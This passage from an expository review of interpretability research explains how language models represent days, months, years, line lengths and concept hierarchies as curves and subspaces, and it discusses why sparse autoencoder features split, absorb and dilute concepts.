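### Adding without rotating

These interventions change the starting day, but they don't show how the model adds two days to it. Engels and colleagues also found a circular representation of the answer in Mistral's later layers, and suggested that the model might calculate the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

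In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds $6 + 8 = 14$ as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by moving part of the activation vector at the end of the prompt between calendar questions and plain sums. When they moved it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. (It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit.) The transferred vector also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of months.

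The timing also doesn't fit rotation. The answer began to form at layer 18, before a circle of days or months appeared at the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. For intervals within one cycle, most of the errors were on questions that ran past the end of the week or year, which should be no harder for a model that rotates. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, the model often reached the right sum but gave the wrong month. The correct number was present in 63% of the transfers from month questions that the model had got wrong.

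Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, which Engels and colleagues did not test. The two results are compatible if the circle identifies the starting month and another mechanism does the addition. That mechanism also uses circles, but they represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. The evidence for multidimensional features in calendar tasks is therefore good, but the evidence that models solve these tasks by moving around the calendar circle is much weaker.

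### Olah's definition of linearity

The circles seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers had often stated as the claim that every feature is a direction. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in July 2024 that this wording, including his own team's, had combined two separate claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

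- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger version of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

A circle can have both properties. Suppose Monday is $(1, 0)$ and a feature for French text lies along a third axis. A French sentence that strongly concerns Monday could then be $(2, 0, 1)$, and one that mentions Monday in passing could be $(0.5, 0, 1)$. In the first two coordinates, the angle gives the day and the length gives its strength. If $(1, 0)$ stood for Monday and $(2, 0)$ for Tuesday, the representation wouldn't be linear in Olah's sense, even though it used only one direction.

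Under this definition, each point on the circle gives the direction of a ray from the centre, and each ray is like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. A probe for "Tuesday" can still use a single direction. This is why Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt easily to multidimensional features, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would force researchers to start over. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction, and call their circles linear because each lies in a flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

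The GPT-2 clusters fit Olah's description fairly well. Their strongest principal component measures intensity and determines the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Olah also warned against treating everything outside a neat circle as noise. Nearby points on a circle have similar directions, and a model may need extra dimensions to tell them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found in small-scale experiments that the months follow a circle in the first two dimensions and a wave in the third.

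### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

If every point on the circle defines a ray, one could also describe the circle as a collection of one-dimensional features. Olah suggested that it would help decide between these descriptions to ask whether some set of directions divides the space particularly naturally, and whether the representation is continuous. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, the circle represents a continuous quantity and not just seven separate days.

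In a similar test, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 vectors onto the plane of the days. The "very early" versions moved towards the previous day and the "very late" ones towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found further apparent evidence of continuity. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the model's activation along this curve shifted its answer gradually from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line across the middle made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours.

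Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then tested both results and concluded that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, where changing the vector changes the output almost directly. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. The later layers apparently pull intermediate points towards one day or the other.

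The time of day had a small effect. On an evenly spaced ring, midnight should be about 26 degrees from the middle of a day. In prompts with explicit clock times, Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day outside the ring.

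Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed close to the ray for one of the days, and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. This resembles Olah's idea that a vector's length represents intensity, since a less certain day has a shorter vector.

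The gaps between days may not be entirely empty. In Mistral's SAE clusters, "weekend" was between Saturday and Sunday, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test words like that. "Weekend" could be an eighth separate state, or a sign that intermediate positions can have a meaning. The uneven response around the ring was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL than in Llama and Mistral. Because there are only seven days, they may be a poor guide to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

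Whether the days count as one multidimensional feature depends on the definition. They fail Olah's continuity test, at least for the time of day, but still score well on the indices of Engels and colleagues, which don't require continuity. Treating the days as seven ordinary one-dimensional features is also problematic, because under the superposition hypothesis the directions of different features should be almost perpendicular. Neighbouring days on an even ring are only 51 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.62, so a Monday vector of strength 5 would give a reading of 3.1 along Tuesday's direction. If we ignored the shared plane, we would treat this overlap as interference, when it seems to reflect which days are neighbours.

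### How common such features are

Apart from the circles, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features. They inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral and found no other clear examples. In GPT-2, several clusters scored higher than the days of the week but had no obvious meaning. The researchers gave four possible reasons for finding so few: they may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may have missed some, or there may not be many. They acknowledged that their definitions are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that a model uses a feature as a unit.

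Later work suggests that the clustering was at least part of the problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that SAE entries for different parts of one shape don't need to have similar directions. They grouped entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. In three known cases (colours, days and temperature), this separated each concept's entries much more cleanly than grouping by similar direction did.

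In Llama 3.1 8B, their method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without those concepts being specified in advance. It also found a previously unreported shape for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. However, a curved shape is not necessarily irreducible in Engels and colleagues' sense, so these shapes can't simply be added to the list of circles.

Another option is to build the multidimensional hypothesis into the SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaced single directions with small groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the entire ring of months in calendar order, whereas a standard SAE spread the months over many entries. In GPT-2, however, the new SAE reconstructed activation vectors less accurately than a standard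 one of the same size.

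## Why related meanings form curves and hierarchies, and how context moves them

Models from different companies represent days and months as circles, and years and colours as curves. Researchers call such a shape a representation manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space whose points stand for the possible values of one concept. There are two proposed explanations for these shapes. One gives conditions under which distances along the shape match distances within the concept, and the other derives the shape from how often words occur together.

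### Concepts as values with distances

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two. The distance between two dates is the number of days separating them by the shorter way round the year, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. A concept that is either present or absent has a single value, while a hierarchy has values arranged in a tree.

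Like Olah, they let the length of a concept's vector represent the concept's strength and the direction represent its value. Let $\phi(z)$ be the unit vector in the direction for the value $z$. They first assume that $\phi$ is continuous and one-to-one, so nearby values have nearby directions and no two values share a direction. If the set of values is also compact (roughly, bounded and including its end points), the shape in activation space must have the same topology as the concept. For example, a range of years becomes a curve with two ends, and a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop.

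Topology ignores stretching, so the loop could still squeeze half the year into one corner. The second assumption limits this. For nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),$$

where $g$ is a smooth function that falls as the distance grows from zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and for small distances $g(d^2)$ is approximately $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$. Therefore

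$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d(z,z').$$

The model rescales every small step of a path by the same factor, so the path's length along the manifold is proportional to its length in the concept. For example, if dates were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the factor would be $2\pi/365$, and a 30-day path would be about 0.52 long at any time of year. Straight-line distances don't have this property, because a winding curve can bring distant values close together.

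Modell and colleagues tested colour names and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, which supports the first assumption.

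The second assumption failed for years at first, because recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910, and the correlation with distance along the curve was 0.99. For dates, the ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. The fit for colours was weaker.

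The logarithmic scale is plausible, but the researchers chose it after the obvious one had failed. The theory is hard to refute because it lets researchers choose the distance. It also predicts little about how the days of the week are arranged if they are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded. With no values in between, any seven different vectors satisfy both assumptions.

The theory suggests why the curves bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. Later layers take weighted sums of activations. If years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would rise or fall steadily from 1900 to 1999. If the model also had a coordinate for the square of the year's position, a weighted sum could peak in the 1950s.

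### A circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the shapes come from. They begin with word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the quantity that matters is approximately

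$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

It is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Embedding methods such as word2vec in effect find the leading eigenvectors of $M$, the vectors that it stretches most without changing their direction. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on the number of months between them. This was close to true in English Wikipedia, where $M_{ij}$ fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

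The days of the week make a small enough case to work out by hand. Number the days from 0 to 6, and let $c_m$ be the similarity of two days that are $m$ steps apart around the week, where $m$ is at most 3. Now multiply the matrix by a wave that gives day $j$ the value $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$. For day $i$, the days $m$ steps before and after it contribute

$$c_m\left[\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+m)}{7} + \cos\frac{2\pi k(i-m)}{7}\right] = 2c_m\cos\frac{2\pi km}{7}\,\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{7}.$$

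The result is the same wave again, multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{m=1}^{3} c_m \cos\frac{2\pi km}{7}.$$

A sine wave gives the same factor, so each $k$ from 1 to 3 has a pair of eigenvectors, a cosine and a sine. For $k = 0$ the wave is constant and doesn't distinguish between days.

Suppose the similarities are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps apart. Then $\lambda_0 = 2.75$, $\lambda_1 \approx 1.29$, $\lambda_2 \approx 0.48$ and $\lambda_3 \approx 0.36$. Apart from the constant, the leading eigenvectors are the cosine and sine that go once around the week, and they give day $j$ the coordinates

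$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_1}{7}}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right) \approx 0.61\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right).$$

These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The other two pairs add smaller circles in other planes, with radii of 0.37 and 0.32, which make the ring look rippled in three dimensions.

The symmetry alone guarantees a circle, but the calendar order also requires similarity to fall as days get further apart. If days three steps apart had a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs had 0, the $k = 2$ pair would lead, and the order around the circle would be Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

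Karkada and colleagues tested months, dates, years and US states rather than weekdays, where the difference between working days and the weekend might weaken the symmetry. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't fit the pattern of the years around them. The internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B formed similar shapes.

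They then replaced every count for a pair of months with the value expected by chance, so the data no longer contained any direct evidence that March is close to April. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the order, because "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. In a smaller test, the months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the months and number words such as "one" and "two" were not. The time of year affects so many words that the 144 entries for pairs of months have little influence on the leading eigenvectors.

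A model can therefore acquire a calendar circle without ever calculating with dates. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but answers calendar questions no better than chance. However, the proofs apply only to fixed word vectors. The match with language models has been observed, but the theory doesn't yet derive it.

### Counting characters along a curve

The best evidence that a model computes with such a curve comes from a less familiar quantity, the number of characters in the current line of text. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. For this it needs the current line's character count, the line width and the length of the next word, although its input consists only of token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025),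 Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, and the ranges were wider for longer lines. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly from the activations after layer 1 ($R^2 = 0.985$), so accurate linear prediction does not show that the model represents the count along a straight line.

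In one test, the lines were at most 50 characters wide, the current line had 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needed ten characters, so the model correctly predicted a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, only within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Erasing those dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next.

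To find out how much room is left, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores in a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Attention heads make the comparison by taking dot products. In a simplified version with plain circles, let the count be at angle $a$ and the width at angle $b$. If a head first rotates the count by an angle $\delta$, the dot product is

$$\cos(a + \delta - b),$$

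which is largest when the width is ahead of the count by exactly $\delta$. The head therefore responds most strongly at a fixed distance from the end of the line, however wide the lines are. In Haiku, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this transformation and nearly 1 after it, at a small offset. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could do so together.

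In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

A straight line would make the comparison much harder. The dot product of two positions on a line is their product, which grows with the count and the width whether or not they are close. A line with 150 positions would also need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid both problems but need 150 dimensions. A rippled curve is a compromise that needs only six.

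Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make the model miss a line break. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the symbols "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

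### Choosing between shapes

Character counts have exact values and an obvious order. For other concepts, researchers have to decide which of several shapes fits best, and standard methods such as PCA offer no common score. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a candidate shape, such as a circle, and calculate the distance $d_{ij}$ that each pair of examples should have on it. They then learn a linear projection $W$ that brings the distances between activations as close as possible to these targets. The remaining error on new examples, called the stress, is

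$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

One study compared seven shapes on short texts about three people and times, such as who took a bus on which date. At the end of the prompt, a circle usually fitted dates best and a logarithmic line fitted durations best. The results were similar for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The durations in the texts were spaced logarithmically, so the logarithmic fit may be an artifact of the data.

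The shape also depended on the question. When the task was to find the only person born in spring, the dates formed separate clusters instead of a circle. The model seems to rearrange the same information to suit the task. But the dates also formed a circle when the question was who took the bus first, which requires only their order from January to December. A circle puts the two ends of the year next to each other, so here it looks more like a product of language statistics than an adaptation to the question.

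Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the dimensions they had identified in Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell even when they disturbed only two of them, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs the information in those dimensions, but the test doesn't show that it needs the shape. Several shapes often had nearly the same stress, and separating them took 500 rounds of resampling. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may have several valid arrangements at once.

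A shape may also belong to a different concept than the one being studied. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, checked this for addition and multiplication in three models. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the last digit of the answer depends only on $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a shape for the last digit could be a shape for that partial product. They removed related quantities from the activations and counted a shape as the concept's own only if the evidence for it then grew. The evidence did not grow in 81% of 1,330 tests. This criterion is strict, and a digit's shape is expected to fail it when another quantity completely determines the digit. But the same doubt applies to the clusters for seasons, since a date determines its season.

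### Hierarchies

Many concepts are related as parts or kinds rather than as positions on a scale. For example, Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. Modell and colleagues' framework allows for such tree-like hierarchies, but they did not test any. Karkada and colleagues say that hierarchical structure is still unexplained.

In 2024, Park, Choe and colleagues studied how models represent hierarchy in their unembedding vectors, which a model uses at its last step to score each possible next token. They found that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy occupied approximately perpendicular subspaces, and that the members of a category formed the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. If the direction that separates mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", adding it makes a representation more specific without changing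 how strongly it represents "animal". But the method covers only single-token words and only this final set of vectors.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. Their data included names of several tokens and covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level, they learned a linear map from the vector of a child to that of its parent:

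$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ might be the vector for Osaka and $o$ the vector for Japan. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction on which Japanese cities should score highly. The method assigns each city to the country whose direction gives the largest dot product.

Sakata and colleagues tested the maps on branches held out of training. For places, for example, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organisations, with the other domains in between. To test whether the model uses these directions, they took prompts such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35 to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Success rates in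 Qwen3 14B were much lower, so that model may store much of what it uses in a form that the method misses.

Results were best when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models that have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. This is a small part of the space, but far more than the two dimensions of a circle or the six used for the character count. The number may partly reflect how many categories the model has to distinguish.

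The subspaces also differed between domains. A map learned from one domain could often find the right parents in another, but interventions with it mostly failed. The model therefore doesn't seem to have one set of directions for "is part of" or "is a kind of" that works for both cities and animals. The levels don't always agree with each other either. For example, the maps placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next.

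Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the hierarchies have a similar structure in every domain. They compared the overall shapes of the sets of points and found distances of 0.3 to 2.5 between most pairs of domains, but about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. Part of this gap may come from the procedure, because only the hierarchy points had passed through the learned maps.

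### Whether a concept has one fixed place

All these shapes place a concept at a particular point, but a word's activation vector changes with the text before it. Karkada and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the vector for "May" on its own lay away from the circle of months, presumably because the word is also a verb. When "May" came after the words "The month of the year is", its vector moved closer to its place on the circle from layer to layer.

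New evidence can also move a representation from one part of a manifold to another. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, and it inferred their average and spread. Its activations for different averages lay on a curve. When the true average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions quickly centred on the new value but were too spread out for about 300 tokens. Steering the model in a straight line from one average towards the other also made its predictions too spread out, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to the intended spread.

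Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied movement of this kind for about 1,000 ordinary words. They treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context, and describe the effect of a context as a displacement:

$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0).$$

Here $r(w,\tau)$ is the activation vector at the word $w$ after the text $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ is the neutral text "Thinking of the following concept:". The other texts direct attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The study covers 23 models from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia), with up to 32 billion parameters.

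A good part of the movement a context causes is common to all words. The reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees between a word's displacement and the average displacement, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. The displacements still varied from word to word, so a context does more than add the same vector to each one. The most important direction of variation explained only 7 to 15% of these differences.

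In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details, two properties of the words predicted these differences consistently but only modestly. More concrete words deviated less from the average direction (correlations of $-0.21$ to $-0.41$), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far ($-0.22$ to $-0.32$).

Hu and colleagues then tested whether displacements in one model could predict those in another. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted the displacement of each in a target model as a weighted average of the displacements of the other words in that same model:

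$$\hat{\phi}_{\text{target}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_{\text{target}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

The weight $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in the source model, Qwen2.5-7B. If "bridge" moves in nearly the same direction as "tunnel" in Qwen, the prediction for "bridge" in Llama gives a large weight to how "tunnel" moves in Llama. The predictions were better than chance for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at all three depths tested, both for how far words moved and for how their directions differed from the average. Shuffled weights and random vectors gave results near zero. The pattern of which words a context affects in similar ways is therefore partly shared across the models, even though their activation spaces have different axes.

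This agreement was greater among more capable models. Across models, similarity to the displacements in Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 0.31 with model size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could explain both the higher scores and the closer agreement. They ran all their tests in English.

Whether the concept itself moves is less clear. The vector at "bridge" also contains information about the preceding text, and a prompt about sensory properties may cause the model to add the bridge's colour and shape to a component that stays the same. The displacement would then still differ from word to word, as Hu and colleagues observed. Subtracting whole activation vectors can't distinguish this from a change in the concept itself. A better test would look for a subspace that still identifies the word but barely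 changes between contexts.

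## When one concept is spread over many features

### Features that miss their own concept

The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on an encyclopedia's opening sentence in every language that Templeton and colleagues reported. In July 2024, Anthropic gave the best-known features from the same work a harder test, on ordinary text. The test covered four concepts, which were the bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated their relevance from 0 to 10, after writing out its reasons. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with each other and with the researchers' spot checks. The bridge was too rare in the sample to measure its feature's sensitivity on ordinary text, so Anthropic has graded only that feature's specificity.

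The test was generous, because it counted a feature as active if it activated on any token in the snippet. Even so, the other three features did not activate on most of the highly relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature missed a passage on why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10. The transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, both rated 9.

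The researchers then looked for features that responded to more of the snippets rated 9 or higher, and found many. One feature, which seems to respond to the history of tourist attractions, was active on every such snippet about attractions, though it missed some when they lowered the rating threshold. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, many of which have nothing to do with brains. For transit, the researchers couldn't tell what the most sensitive feature stood for. High sensitivity is therefore not enough to identify the right feature, since a feature active on every text would have perfect sensitivity for every concept.

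Other features covered some of the gaps. One tended to activate near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature was inactive. The snippets also seemed to fall into several types, each with its own set of active features. So one feature's sensitivity is a poor measure of how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. Suppose three features are active on 40, 35 and 30 out of 100 relevant snippets, with little overlap. None has a sensitivity above 40%, but together they could cover all 100.

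However, Anthropic could not account for every clear instance in this way. Some of the missing features may be too rare for an SAE to learn. Olah points out that the dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check. They used SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. In one of these, one feature was active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". A probe using both features recognised the letter much better than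 a probe using only one. This kind of splitting does little harm, because the narrower features are easy to identify and combine.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE at layer 3, one feature seemed to detect words that begin with S. Its F1 score as a classifier was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" and its variants activated instead.

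The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly as the S feature, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation vector. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. Removing it had no significant effect if they first deleted the S component from its direction, so the "short" feature had taken over the role of the S feature for this one word.

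The sparsity penalty causes an SAE to spread one concept over many features. Take a general concept, "bridge", with direction $f_1$, and let $f_2$ be the direction for what is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A text about some other bridge has the activation $f_1$, and a text about the Golden Gate has $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features for the Golden Gate. It could instead have a single feature for $f_1 + f_2$ and leave the general bridge feature inactive on the Golden Gate. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses only one feature at a time.

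Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and prove that the average penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general}},$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of texts about the Golden Gate and $p_{\text{general}}$ is the share about other bridges. If these are 5% and 20%, complete absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This formula counts only the strengths of the features. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used also takes into account the length of each direction, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for the combined one. The result is then about 0.27, so absorption still pays.

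Experiments on artificial data confirmed the proof. An SAE with four entries recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general one into the specific one. Even when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, the SAE's general feature fell to 0.67 of its usual strength whenever both were present.

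Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in sparser dictionaries, and the reverse in less sparse ones. None of the dictionaries matched a linear probe. The measured rates are probably too low, because they count only cases where none of the main features activate and a single other feature replaces them. This evidence concerns only spelling, so it doesn't show how often absorption explains the features' failure to activate in Anthropic's test. But absorption should occur when a general concept has many specific instances, as brain sciences and tourist attractions do.

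### Whether dictionary features are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE of the right size would give a complete list of features that don't divide any further. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some added information the smaller SAE had lacked, so the smaller list was incomplete. They also trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an existing SAE. Many directions from large SAEs turned out to be combinations of features like those in a smaller one.

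Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier example in which a meta-SAE broke an Einstein feature down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce this result, because if the Einstein feature had taken over from those general features, its direction would contain theirs.

Enlarging a dictionary can even hide how a model organises its concepts. Suppose a model has six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and represents a red square by adding the red direction to the square direction. A dictionary with nine entries could give each coloured shape its own feature. Each coloured shape would then need one active feature instead of two, and every feature would have a clear label, but the dictionary would not show that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every training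 text could reconstruct the model's activations on those texts without explaining how the model organises them.

This is a problem for what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a model's whole computation consists of directions with simple meanings, so that a long enough list of them would describe it completely. Critics also argue that a model might use internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the text, such as a count of how many times it has repeated a step, and that it might know something without having a feature for it. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly by using many small procedures, none of which represents the rule. If some of Claude's knowledge is like this, a missing feature for a coffee shop doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary was too small.

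### Dictionaries and curved shapes

Concepts whose values lie along a curve, such as years and temperatures, are also spread over several SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it, with no more features than the curve's surrounding flat space has dimensions. The SAE shatters the curve if different features cover different stretches of it, such as one feature for each day of the week. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many features overlap but no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

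The first test used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. How well the SAE captured the shapes depended on how many features it could use at once. It broke them into unrelated pieces with very few features, captured them best with about four, and diluted them with many more. The same shape can therefore look like separate features or like one compact group, depending on a setting the researcher chooses.

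Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained at least 85% of the variance in the activations. For each known shape, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the features could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape needed, which is dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. The full set of features preserved the curve, but it could not be recognised from any single feature.

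This could explain two common complaints about SAEs. Steering with one feature is often unreliable, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. SAEs trained from different random starts also learn different features, as expected if there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues used a model from physics, the Ising model. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

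$$p(s) \propto \prod_i e^{u_i s_i}\;\prod_{i<j} e^{w_{ij} s_i s_j}.$$

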